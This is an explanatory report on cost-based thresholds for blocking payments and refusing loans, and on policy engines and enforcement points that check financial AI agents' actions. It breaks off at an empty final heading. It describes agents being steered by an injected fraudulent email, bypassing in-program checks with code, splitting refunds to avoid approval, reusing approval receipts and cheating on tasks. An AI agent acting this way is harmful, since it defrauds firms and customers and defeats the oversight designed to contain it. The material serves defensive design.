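Suppose allowing a fraudulent payment costs £1,000 (L) and blocking a genuine one costs £10 (C). Blocking then costs less on average when the chance of fraud is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. At a 2% chance, allowing the payment costs £20 on average and blocking it costs £9.80, so the bank should block the payment even though it is 98% likely to be genuine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about large card purchases.

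The fraud probability above which a bank should refuse a purchase depends on the amount. In Elkan's example, refusing a genuine purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a genuine purchase earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 purchase if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 purchase if it is above 3.8%. A threshold that varies with the amount is still a strong method. *From Prediction to Decision* (2026) uses one as the main comparison for a model trained with the costs of blocking and passing payments built in.

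The same rule applies to loans. After funding costs, the lender earns £500 on the £10,000 loan described earlier if the borrower repays, and loses £6,400 if the borrower defaults. The lender should therefore refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 500/6,900, or 7.2%.

The threshold also depends on whose costs go into the formula. If the bank refunds only half of a customer's £1,000 loss, its own L is £500 and its threshold rises to about 2%. A C of £10 may be about right for the bank but is far too low for a customer whose house purchase falls through because the deposit didn't arrive.

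### Why most fraud alerts are false

Suppose a bank processes 10 million payments, of which 1 in 10,000 is fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of good payments. It therefore catches 900 of the 1,000 frauds, but also flags 49,995 of the 9,999,000 good payments. Fewer than 2% of the alerts are right, because good payments outnumber frauds so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alerts.

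Blocking every flagged payment may still be worthwhile. If each fraud costs the bank £1,000 and each good payment stopped costs it £10, the bank saves £900,000 and spends £499,950. But if stopping a good payment cost more than £18, the bank would do better to ignore the detector.

The bank would do better still to block only the alerts with high scores. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring alerts include 500 of the frauds, and the other 49,895 include 400. The chance of fraud is 50% in the top group and 0.8% in the rest, which is below the threshold. Blocking only the top group saves £500,000 at a cost of £5,000. The bank catches 400 fewer frauds than it would by blocking every alert, but it ends up £94,950 better off.

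Real fraud can be even rarer than in this example. About 1 in 18,000 Pix payments (0.0056%) leads to an accepted fraud claim. In the simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, about 6% of alerts were correct.

A detector's catch rate means little without its false positive rate. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested a detector on simulated payments by AI agents. It caught 26% of attacks when they set it to flag at most 1% of honest sessions, and 69% when they let it flag up to 20%.

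### Paying for more information

A bank can also delay or escalate a payment to learn more before deciding. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) traces the underlying idea to Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on software that may decline to classify a case, with a smaller penalty for declining than for making a mistake.

Suppose a review costs £4 and the reviewer is always right. With L at £1,000 and C at £10, the bank should allow payments with less than a 0.4% chance of fraud, escalate those between 0.4% and 60%, and block the rest. But real reviewers make mistakes. Zeimarani and colleagues assume, without a public source, that analysts refuse 55% of the scam payments they review and wrongly refuse 3% of good ones. The table shows the average cost of each response at three levels of risk, and its last column uses these assumed rates.

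| Chance of fraud | Allow | Block | Escalate to a perfect reviewer | Escalate to a fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | £2.00 | £9.98 | £4.00 | £5.20 |
| 1% | £10.00 | £9.90 | £4.00 | £8.80 |
| 5% | £50.00 | £9.50 | £4.00 | £26.79 |

With the fallible reviewer, escalation is the cheapest choice only when the probability of fraud is between about 0.8% and 1.2%. Above that range, blocking the payment is cheaper because the reviewer would let nearly half the frauds through. The calculation also assumes that somebody reviews the payment in time. If nobody does, a held Pix payment goes through by default, and in one simulated staffing pattern, over half the alerts expired without review.

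For very small payments, human review costs more than it can save. Srivastava and Paul of Gordon AI, which builds fraud detection for AI agents, found that the median payment in their production data was $0.007. They assume a review costs $1, or 143 times as much. Running their detector on the test traffic would cost $138 to protect $18 of payments. Even at ten cents a review, it would cost more than the payments were worth. They conclude that a person should review the agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than review individual payments. Checking payments one by one starts to make sense when the median payment is above about five cents.

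Delaying a decision can cost less than reviewing it, but it helps only if new information may arrive in the meantime. Suppose a call to the cash-machine repair company costs £5 in staff time and paying the invoice a day late costs nothing. With £18,400 at stake, the call is worth making if the chance of forgery is more than 1 in 3,680, assuming the call would expose it. For a trader trying to sell in a falling market, however, each minute of delay may add to the loss.

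The firm can also change the action. Tallam lists narrowing an agent's powers and modifying an action among the alternatives to simply approving or blocking it. For example, the bank could send a new supplier £500 now and hold the rest until the supplier confirms receipt. This reduces L, so the bank can accept a higher chance of fraud on the first payment.

### Where the cost rule fails

The rule needs a well-calibrated probability, meaning that about 2% of the payments scored at 2% are bad. Many scores aren't well calibrated, often because developers train fraud models on samples with far more fraud than real traffic. Elkan derived a correction for this. Suppose half the payments in the training sample were fraudulent and the model gives a live payment a 90% chance of fraud, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 live payments is fraudulent, and nothing else about the payments has changed,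 the bank has to divide those odds by 9,999. The corrected probability is about 0.09%, so the bank should let the payment through.

An overconfident model can cause the opposite mistake. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical example in which a doctor should act if a patient's risk is above one third. The patient's true risk is 40%, but the model pushes its estimates towards the extremes and gives 23%, so a doctor who follows the rule misses the case.

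Blocking payments based on inaccurate fraud scores can cost far more than the fraud itself. Zeimarani and colleagues added noise to their simulated fraud model until it gave huge numbers of payments the maximum score. Blocking every payment with that score stopped about 423,000 good payments in 20 days. The combined cost of fraud and wrongful blocks was 7.8 times the value the fraudsters were trying to steal, and about ten times the cost of letting every payment through. Such errors can be hard for a real bank to notice because it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent.

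The rule also applies to each payment separately, so it misses losses that share a cause. For example, it would allow 1,000 payments of £1,000 that each have a 0.5% chance of being bad, with an average total loss of £5,000. If the risks are independent, the bank will probably lose between £1,000 and £9,000. If all the payments rely on the same supplier record and there is a 0.5% chance that a thief has changed it, the average is still £5,000, but the bank has a 1 in 200 chance of losing £1 million. The bank therefore needs a limit on its total loss from any one fault, as well as a threshold for each payment.

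Some actions have no known maximum loss. A trader who sells borrowed shares has to buy them back later, at a price that has no upper limit. The firm has to cap the size of the position and arrange a way out of it before it can reasonably estimate L.

The rule does not apply when the law forbids an action outright. For sanctions, a bank needs a legal judgement about how close a match must be before it stops a payment. It cannot justify paying a sanctioned person by showing that the fee exceeds the expected fine. It also cannot treat L as infinite, because the threshold would fall to zero and the bank would have to block every payment with the slightest chance of a match. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), screening both parties to every transfer flags a very high number of payments, and most of the flags prove false. Banks can't verify the flags in the time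 an instant transfer allows, so for EU asset freezes the regulation requires them to check their customers instead of each payment.

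## Checks between an AI agent and the action it proposes

A bank needs a way to enforce its rules on when to block a payment. When an AI agent proposes an action, a policy engine decides whether it may proceed, and a separate component, the enforcement point, allows or blocks it accordingly. The action can take effect only by passing through the enforcement point.

### From a proposal to a structured request

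The agent that pays the cash-machine invoice runs on a language model, which produces text. Software cannot reliably apply a spending limit to a paragraph of text, so the model has to output the proposed payment as a tool call, which has set fields like a form. The call names a tool, here the one that sends payments, and gives the payee, account number, amount and date. The program that runs the agent rejects the call if a field is missing or the amount is not a number.

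Joshi and colleagues built a prototype called AgenticRei that intercepts the tool call before it reaches the payment system and reduces it to the actor, the proposed action and the action's target. It also collects any credentials that came with the request, such as a signed waiver from the compliance department. It discards credentials from issuers that are not trusted under the policy and gives no weight to an agent's unsupported claim that it has a waiver.

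The engine then looks for rules that match the three items. It refuses the action if no rule covers it, and also if the engine crashes or runs out of time, which engineers call failing closed. The enforcement point either lets the call through or returns a message to the agent about the violation, and the model has no part in the decision. In early tests on one machine, the whole check took under 10 milliseconds, most of it spent sending the request to the engine and returning the answer. The prototype only simulates signature verification, so a working version would probably take a little longer.

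In AgenticRei, a permission can also carry a duty. For example, an agent may install software on a company's computer if it accepts a duty to notify the head of information security by a deadline, and a separate component raises an alarm if the agent misses it. Such duties suit actions that the firm can still undo. If a bank has to confirm a supplier's new account number, it should make the confirmation a condition of paying, because confirming the number after an instant payment is too late.

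### Why the check has to sit outside the model

The bank could instead write "never pay a supplier whose details have just changed" in the agent's prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. This would make the payment less likely, but nothing would block the payment if the model still proposed it. The bank's instruction and the thief's email both reach the model as text, and the model may follow the email. Even without a thief, the model may ignore or misinterpret the instruction, as Kaptein and colleagues note. In safety tests from the security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), AI agents cheated on their tasks in under 1% to over 60% of runs, depending on the model.

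Some security frameworks, such as A2AS, rely on rules in the prompt. Joshi and colleagues report that A2AS's designers acknowledge that a model may misinterpret these rules or follow them only in part. Checks inside the agent's own program are also weak. An agent that can write code could use it to bypass them, and the bank can't update or audit them separately from the agent, as Kaptein and colleagues point out.

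If an agent has no permission to send payments, it cannot send one, even if an email persuades it to try. But an ordinary permission depends only on the agent and the type of action. The invoice agent may need permission both to edit supplier records and to pay suppliers, and the danger comes from using these permissions one after the other.

### Rules that take the earlier steps into account

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function that looks at the whole path the agent has taken:

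π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1.

A is the agent, with registered facts such as its purpose and owner. P is the list of steps it has completed, with each step's inputs and outputs. The proposed next action is s, and Σ is a record that all the firm's agents share, for example of which agents have read confidential data. The result is the probability that action s would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation.

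An ordinary access permission is a special case that does not depend on P or Σ and returns 0 or 1. A prompt changes what the agent is likely to propose but does not evaluate any proposal, so it is not a case.

For the invoice agent, the bank could write a rule that returns 1 if s is a payment to a supplier whose account details have changed since staff last confirmed them using a phone number the bank held before the change. Otherwise, the rule returns 0. The bank would then set its engine to escalate any payment that scores 1.

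| What happens | Supplier's details | Engine's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads an email with new bank details for the repair company | Confirmed | Allow |
| The agent proposes to enter the new account number | Confirmed | Allow |
| The agent proposes to pay £18,400 to the new account | Changed, not confirmed | Escalate |
| A clerk calls the repair company, which has not changed banks, and restores the old number | Confirmed | No proposal to check |
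| The agent proposes to pay £18,400 to the old account | Confirmed | Allow |

Both the edit and the first payment would pass if the engine checked them separately. The rule allows the edit because most changes are genuine and the bank can easily reverse one. It acts at the payment, the last point at which the bank can prevent the loss by itself. Suppose the bank pays 2,000 invoices a month and 30 of them follow a change of details. At £5 a call, the rule costs £150 a month, so preventing one £18,400 theft would pay for ten years of calls.

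To apply this rule, the engine needs only the times of the last change and the last confirmation, not the agent's whole history. The bank should store both times with the supplier's record, so that the rule also covers changes made by a different agent or a member of staff. If the engine stores them with the agent's current task instead, a thief can send the email on Monday and the invoice on Tuesday, when a new task starts with an empty history. Tallam describes a bank agent that can update payees and start transfers, and proposes rules that depend on what the agent did earlier in the same session. Those rules would miss the two-day version of the fraud.

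When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

If any policy returns 1, the total is 1, as it should be. But if 20 policies each return 3%, the total is 46%, and the engine may block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The formula also treats the policies as independent, although one fact, such as a new supplier, may raise several scores. Nobody has yet calibrated these scores against real violations. In the product sold by Kyvvu, where two of the paper's authors work, they indicate how serious a concern is, not how probable a violation is. Policies that return only 0 or 1 avoid most of these problems, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to work this way.

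### SAGE-Fin and approval for one exact action

A sound approval can become dangerous if the agent changes the action afterwards or if conditions change before the agent acts. SAGE-Fin, which Tang and colleagues designed for financial agents, deals with both problems for trades, messages to customers and changes to a firm's own risk rules.

Suppose a trading agent writes that momentum in a share is strong and that the fund should buy now. SAGE-Fin converts this into a typed request, here for a live trade, and rejects any text it can't convert. The type determines what evidence the request needs. A live trade needs, among other things, a fresh price, the user's authorisation, a test of the strategy on data its developers did not use to build it, and an estimate of slippage, the gap between the expected price and the price the order will get.

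SAGE-Fin records evidence that is missing, outdated or outside the request's scope as "coverage debt", which reduces what the agent may do. For example, a request with a fresh price but no slippage estimate is downgraded from a live trade to a simulated one, or refused if the trading system requires the estimate. SAGE-Fin sets separate limits based on the evidence, the state of the account and market conditions. It applies the strictest of these, so even a very strong buy signal can't make up for a missing risk check.

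A request that passes gets a receipt that lists the type of action, the account, the maximum size, an expiry time and the conditions that must still hold when the agent uses it. The receipt also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the exact text of the instruction. Changing any character of the instruction changes the hash, so a receipt for buying 100 shares will not work for buying 101.

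Just before the trade, the system rebuilds the request from current data and checks everything again. Suppose the agent gets a receipt at 10:00 on condition that the market is not under stress. If prices fall sharply at 10:02 and the agent sends the order at 10:03, the trading system rejects the order, even if the receipt was due to last until 10:10. The agent can't make the receipt valid again by adding new evidence and has to apply for another. In the prototype, a small live trade in Microsoft shares passed under normal conditions but failed in simulations of a stressed market and of a fund with no risk budget left.

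Changes to risk rules have to go through more stages. If a manager says "block strategies when drawdown exceeds five percent", SAGE-Fin drafts a rule and lists the details the manager left out, which staff must fill in. The rule must then pass validation, a replay of test cases and a trial in which its decisions aren't enforced. Passing one stage only makes the rule eligible for the next, and its owner must approve it before it takes effect.

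Tang and colleagues wrote 616 test cases, most of them generated by varying conditions such as data age, market state and position size. They ran each case through five sets of rules, ranging from a simple wording check to the full system. All 3,080 outputs matched the answers they expected. The prototype also made the same yes-or-no decisions as the full rules in all 616 cases and passed 22 automated tests of selected functions.

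The authors say these results show conformance, not safety. They wrote the rules, the cases and the expected answers together, so a perfect match shows that the software does what they specified, but not that the specification would catch the dangerous trades a real agent might propose. For example, the full system wrongly approved none of the 587 cases that call for a refusal, but those are the cases its own policy refuses.

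A weaker version of the system, which checked a receipt only when it was issued, approved 61 of those 587 cases. The final check therefore makes a difference in these examples, but the cases were invented, so they don't show how often conditions change between approval and trade in practice.

The prototype also fails to stop an agent from using a receipt twice for the same action, although it does stop the agent from using it for a different one. With a receipt for the £18,400 invoice, an agent could pay the repair company twice, for a total of £36,800, before the receipt expired. To prevent this, the system would have to record each used receipt in a ledger, in the same operation that releases the payment.

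### How other designs compare

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that some of its authors developed in Barclays' model-risk department. The system tracks the order and timing of an agent's steps with a finite-state machine, a program that records which stage a process has reached. Under one rule, the machine moves to a "pending approval" stage when the agent calls the bank-transfer tool, and reports a violation unless a manager approves within 60 seconds.

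*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. One example rule is triggered by a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member and, if so, asks the user for confirmation. Other rules can stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the model re-examine its plan. A bank should not rely on re-examination as a limit, because it hands the decision back to the model.

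Tallam's five-plane architecture makes each decision in a single "reasoning plane" and carries it out through the systems a firm already uses to control its networks, identities, devices and data. It can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the system seals the record of what happened. It could therefore stop the invoice agent's plan before the agent edits anything.

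| Design | What the authors tested | Result | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE-Fin | 616 cases they wrote themselves | All decisions as expected | Not published |
| MI9 | 1,033 scenarios written by a language model, about a third of them in finance | Detected 99.81% of violations and stopped 57.8% of attempts | Not published |
| AgentSpec | Agents that write code, control robots or drive cars | Stopped over 90% of unsafe code runs and all hazardous robot tasks | 1 to 3 milliseconds per check |
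| Five-plane architecture | The core of the policy engine | Correct limits on delegated authority in every trial | Under 10 microseconds per decision |

For real-time governance, the share of violations MI9 stopped matters more than the share it detected, because detection doesn't reverse a payment that has become final. MI9 still did much better than two combinations of existing tools, which stopped 11.6% and 2.0% of attempts. But Wang and colleagues at Barclays used a language model to write the scenarios and logs and to calculate the scores, so none of these percentages describes a live system.

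The 60-second rule has a similar weakness. It prevents an unapproved transfer only if the enforcement point holds the money while waiting for the manager's approval. An instant transfer can become final in nine seconds, so if MI9 only monitored the transfer, it would report the missing approval 51 seconds too late.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on real agents, but not on financial ones. Its rules reduced the share of safe robot tasks that the agent completed from 58.62% to 54.26%. Tallam cites a similar drop for CaMeL, a system that prevents text in emails and web pages from changing an agent's plan. In a standard security test that includes online banking, an agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

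The published delays would hardly matter for a bank transfer. A high-frequency trading firm would find AgentSpec's few milliseconds too slow but might accept the five-plane engine's microseconds. These figures exclude the time a person takes to approve an action, and a rule that depends on an outside database will take longer.

The five-plane architecture also has the clearest treatment of delegation. An agent may do only what everyone in the chain above it is entitled to do. Suppose a customer allows payments from one account, the bank employee who serves the customer may send up to £5,000, and the agent's task covers only saved payees. The agent can then pay only saved payees, from that account, up to £5,000. Even if a thief takes control of the agent, it has no authority over another customer's money.

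### After a failed check

An agent that meets a refusal may try another way to complete its task. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents onto paths that nobody anticipated. After a serious or repeated violation, the firm therefore has to limit the agent as well as the action. MI9 has four levels of containment:

1. The agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and a person approves its high-risk decisions.
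2. It may finish its current task but cannot start new plans or change its goals until someone reviews it.
3. It loses access to particular tools, or can read data but no longer change them.
4. It moves to an isolated environment in which its tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect.

The levels exist because an abrupt stop can do damage too. If a trading agent has bought shares and is about to offset the risk with a second trade, stopping it between the two leaves the firm exposed. Kill switches in trading have the same problem.

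Wang and colleagues give sample thresholds for an investment bank, which trigger isolation of a trading agent once its position exceeds 150% of its limit. Isolation alone would come far too late. A hard block should refuse any order that would take the position above 100% of the limit, so that isolation is needed only if an agent has somehow got past the block.

An agent can still act after the policy engine revokes its permission if it holds a password or access token that works elsewhere. The firm also has to cancel those credentials and any that the agent has passed to other agents. Short-lived credentials, such as tokens that expire after five minutes, limit the damage if a cancellation fails to get through.

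When a check fails, some earlier steps may already have taken effect. Software engineers handle this by pairing each step in a long process with a compensating transaction that reverses it. For the invoice agent, restoring the old account number reverses the edit, and cancelling a scheduled payment reverses the scheduling. A completed instant payment has no compensating transaction. Tallam sorts actions by whether the firm can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requires a person's explicit approval before an irreversible payment.

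Reversing a change can also cause new errors. Suppose the agent changes the repair company's account number, and an hour later an employee updates the company's phone number. Restoring the whole record would also delete the new phone number. The system should restore only the fields the agent changed, and only if nobody has changed them since.

The bank still owes the repair company £18,400, so someone has to be able to pay the invoice without the agent. This matters most when the policy engine breaks down. Kaptein and colleagues regard failing closed as the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees, but failing closed stops every agent at once. If a bank makes 10,000 payments over a ten-hour day, a one-hour outage leaves 1,000 waiting. If each staff member can check and send 20 payments an hour, clearing the queue would take 50 hours of staff time. The bank needs a backup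 engine, and it should decide in advance which payments staff will make first.

### Records that let someone reconstruct the decision

An investigator looking into a disputed payment needs to know what information the engine had at the time. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing the agent's identity, its steps so far, the shared record, the proposed action, the score, the engine's response and the version of the rules then in force. The investigator can use these to rerun the check and see whether the result is the same.

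AgenticRei stores less in its log, which records the rule that applied, a hash identifying the version of the rules, and the names of the data fields but not their values. An investigator could see that the engine checked an account number, but not which one. Omitting the values protects privacy, because a full record would contain sensitive data. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping decisions in one set of records that auditors can access and the underlying data in another under stricter controls.

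The record must also resist tampering. AgenticRei only adds entries to its log, but if an administrator altered one, nothing in the log would show it. Tallam's engine seals each record so that later changes are detectable. In the invoice case, the seal would protect the evidence of who entered the new account number and when.

### Where the checks can fail

These checks depend on complete mediation, meaning that every consequential action passes through an enforcement point. Banks often have several ways to send money, such as a payments screen, a file upload and an older connection that nobody has removed. Even if 98% of payments are checked, a thief will look for a way to send money through the unchecked routes. The surest remedy is to give only the enforcement point the credentials for the payment system, so that requests by any other route fail.

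Kaptein and colleagues similarly distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent chooses to call the policy engine, from enforced compliance, in which it cannot bypass the engine. In Kyvvu's product, agents call the engine before each step, so the strength of the guarantee depends on whether each installation makes that call unavoidable. Code written by the agent creates another gap. The engine may receive a single step, "run this script", for a script that contains a hundred transfers. The firm has to prohibit such code or run it in an environment that submits each transfer for a separate check.

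Another problem is that some rules can't be stated precisely. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, to turn safety guidelines into AgentSpec rules. From a vague guideline against pouring liquids in ways that lead to unsafe results, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Its rules against deleting important files sometimes covered only the files named in its examples. Newer models may write better rules, but no model can recover a distinction that the guideline leaves out. A bank that told its engine to stop "suspicious changes to supplier records" could expect it to block some legitimate changes and miss some suspicious ones.

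Even a precise rule can miss actions it was meant to catch. A support agent that needs approval for any refund above £100 could instead give a customer seven credits of £90, totalling £630. Tallam would require approval for any action that gives a customer money, whatever the action is called. This closes the gap, but it also sends every £5 credit to a person for approval. A limit on the total each customer receives in a month would catch the seven credits with far fewer approvals.

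The checks can also give wrong results when their data is wrong. In the invoice example, a clerk might confirm the new account by calling the phone number in the thief's email. The clerk would then record the change as confirmed, and the engine would correctly apply its rule and release the money. SAGE-Fin's formal guarantees have the same limit because they assume that its data feeds, clocks and sources of evidence are trustworthy. A bank can reduce the risk by having the engine supply the phone number already on file and by requiring different people to enter and confirm a change.

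There is little evidence from live use in finance. Part of SAGE-Fin has checked real messages to customers at a digital-asset platform, where a team separate from its developers reviewed it and found it useful. Tang and colleagues do not report how many bad messages it stopped, how many good ones it held up or how long the checks took. The parts that control trades and risk rules are still prototypes.

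A bank that wants better evidence has to collect its own. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new rules on real traffic without enforcing them, and recording what they would have blocked. Staff can then review the flagged payments and count the false positives within weeks. Violations the rules miss are much harder to count, because the bank learns of them only when a customer, supplier or auditor finds the error.

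## Credit: checks before an approval or refusal takes effect

A lender usually has days to decide on a loan, so it can run slower checks than a payment firm and repeat any that give a doubtful result. Suppose a hospital technician asks a US lender for $10,000, which she would repay over a year at $908 a month. The lender earns $500 if she repays and loses $6,400 if she defaults. These are the same figures as for the £10,000 loan described earlier, so the lender again breaks even at a 7.2% chance of default.

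The table shows two versions of her application going through the checks in order. The versions differ only in whether the software checks the age of her income record.

| Step | Software accepts the old record | Software fetches a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Income record | 14 months old, $2,600 a month | 3 days old, $3,900 a month |
| Legal exclusions | None apply | None apply |
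| Debt payments as a share of income (limit 43%) | 54% | 36% |
| Estimated chance of default | Not calculated | 5% |
| Middle band | Not reached | A loan officer approves |
| Release | Refusal with reasons | Approval |

### From identity to affordability

The identity check must confirm that the applicant is who she claims to be and that the credit file is hers. Many people share a name, so the software should also compare dates of birth and Social Security numbers, and send partial matches to a person for review.

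The technician worked part-time 14 months ago and now works full-time. She already pays $500 a month on other debts, so the new loan would bring her payments to $1,408. That is 54% of her old income but only 36% of her current one. The software can calculate the monthly income that would change the decision, which is $1,408 ÷ 0.43, or $3,274. Longer hours or a new job could easily have taken her past that figure in 14 months, so the lender should look for a newer income record before refusing her.

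When a credit application is incomplete, US rules let the lender send the applicant a notice requesting the missing information, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. If the applicant replies in time and the lender still refuses credit, it has 30 days to notify them.

Legal exclusions, such as bans on lending to children or people on a sanctions list, are hard blocks. A mistaken exclusion does a lot of damage because it refuses everyone it covers. Until June 2023, the student lender Earnest Operations automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled a case against the company. The rule ran before applicants had completed a full application or anyone had assessed their ability to repay.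 The state alleged that the rule risked discriminating by national origin. Earnest denied this and the other allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). A policy engine would have enforced the same rule as written, so a lawyer needs to approve each exclusion before software applies it.

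The affordability check is separate from the risk score because a borrower can repay a loan on time by falling behind on rent. The lender set the 43% limit in this example itself.

### The score and the middle band

Banks calculate credit scores with several kinds of model, including decision trees and neural networks, according to the Financial Stability Board. The technician's score, a 5% chance of default, is below the 7.2% break-even point but close enough that having a person review the application may be worth the cost.

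Suppose a review costs $40, and loan officers refuse half of the applicants who would default and 15% of those who would repay. If p is the chance of default, the average costs are:

- Approve: 6,400p
- Refuse: 500(1 − p)
- Refer to an officer: 40 + 0.5 × 6,400p + 0.15 × 500(1 − p)

Referral is cheapest when p is between 3.5% and 10.6%, so the technician's application goes to an officer. If officers caught only 30% of future defaulters, that range would narrow to between 5.8% and 7.8%, and the software should approve her application without a review.

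Officers improve on the score only if they have information the model lacks, such as a letter from an employer. They also need rules for overriding it. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override its models on both approvals and prices, with no written policy for exceptions and no set way to record them. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes as a result.

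### When the software should decline to decide

A model gives every applicant a score, even one unlike any borrower in its training data. If it was trained on salaried employees, its score of 5% for a fisherman who earns his whole income in three months may be very unreliable. Abstention means the system detects such cases and passes them to a person without relying on the score.

One way to do this is to measure how unusual each applicant is, for example by the distance to the most similar past borrowers. Developers calculate the same measure for 999 past applicants excluded from the training data. The system abstains and refers the new applicant if no more than nine of the 999 are at least as unusual. Someone from the same population then has at most a (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%, chance of an unnecessary referral. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection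 and Plausible Recourse* (2026) applies a calibrated test of this kind to the advice given to refused applicants, to avoid recommending combinations of characteristics that hardly any real borrower has. The test won't detect that familiar kinds of applicant have started to default more often, as happens in a recession.

A system can also abstain when an applicant resembles past applicants but could plausibly either repay or default. It lists the outcomes it can't rule out, and can refer the case if both are on the list. A single error limit for all borrowers isn't enough. If 4% of borrowers default, a system that predicts repayment for everyone is right 96% of the time, so it meets a 95% target without identifying a single defaulter. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) sets a separate limit for each outcome.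 Across its models and datasets, this raised the share of rare-outcome cases in which the list included the true outcome by 61.7 percentage points on average.

Abstention can also create unequal treatment. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that applicants from groups with little credit data are more likely to get uncertain predictions, and therefore a slower, less consistent human process. The 1% guarantee does not prevent this because it is an average. If one group makes up 10% of applicants, the system could refer 5.5% of that group and 0.5% of everyone else and still average 1%. The lender therefore has to compare referral rates, waiting times and approvals between groups.

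### How a lender derives its reasons

A US lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. The CFPB says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The 2026 change to Regulation B left this duty in place.

With a simple scorecard, the lender can see where the applicant lost the most points. A complex model needs an attribution method, which divides the responsibility for a score among the applicant's characteristics. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe one that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed:

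1. Group related data into factors an applicant can understand, such as missed payments.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors from the reference's values to the applicant's, one at a time, and note how much each switch worsens the score.
4. Repeat this for every possible order and average the results, which gives each factor's Shapley value.
5. Name the factors with the largest values as the reasons.

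Shanklin and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. A short credit history and heavy use of card limits together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
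| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of card limits | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. If the applicant's score has to fall by 3.5 for approval, correcting either of these alone would not be enough. Correcting a mistake in the card data would be enough, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that data. Both columns are correct, but the first divides up the whole gap between the applicant and the reference profile, while the second measures the effect of one change.

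The leading reason for a refusal can also depend on which approved applicants the refused applicant is compared with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports five simulations with 400 refused applicants in each. Switching the comparison from a random sample of people who had narrowly passed to the most similar people in that group changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the simulation's true risk formula changed it for only about 7%.

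In the most extreme case, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit limit. When the applicant was compared with the random sample, missed payments contributed 1.87 to the gap in scores and card-type borrowing contributed −0.07. The similar applicants had all missed payments too, but used less of their limits. When the applicant was compared with them, card-type borrowing contributed 1.14 and missed payments 0.61. US rules allow more than one comparison group, so the same refusal can lawfully produce different leading reasons. A lender should choose its method in advance, or staff could pick whichever reason is hardest to dispute.

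### Holding back a refusal with the wrong reasons

Before sending a notice, the software can test the stated reasons by changing the applicant's record and rerunning the model. If it sets the named factors to the reference profile's values and the model still refuses, the notice has left out something important. The software should also improve the unnamed factors one at a time. In the example above, this would show that the card data also affected the decision, and the lender could name all four factors.

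Testing single factors can miss a penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad, because improving one leaves the penalty in place. The software should also test pairs. With six factors, testing each factor and each pair requires 21 extra runs of the model, which take very little time. If a test fails, the lender holds the refusal until a person has found the cause.

The cause of a refusal can be identified accurately and still make no sense. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses an applicant but accepts the same person for a slightly larger loan. A lender can have its software hold any refusal that would become an approval if the application were changed in a way that should make the loan riskier.

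In the Earnest case, employees who refused an application chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out education factors that the company's models used, such as the average default rate at the applicant's college. When the true reason was missing, employees chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons, but it sometimes produced no specific reason, and the case went to an employee who could not see why the scoring model had refused the application. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that these practices produced inaccurate notices. Checking before launch that every factor in the model had a matching reason would have exposed the gaps in the menu.

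A language model that writes the letter can introduce new errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives the model the three most influential factors, whether each counted for or against the applicant, and typical values for accepted applicants. Software can then check that the letter mentions those factors and does not reverse the effect of any of them.

None of these tests would have helped the technician, because the stated reason would have matched the cause even though the income figure was out of date. The refusal based on her old record would have cited insufficient income, and replacing $2,600 with a higher figure would have reversed it.

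### Experiments with language models

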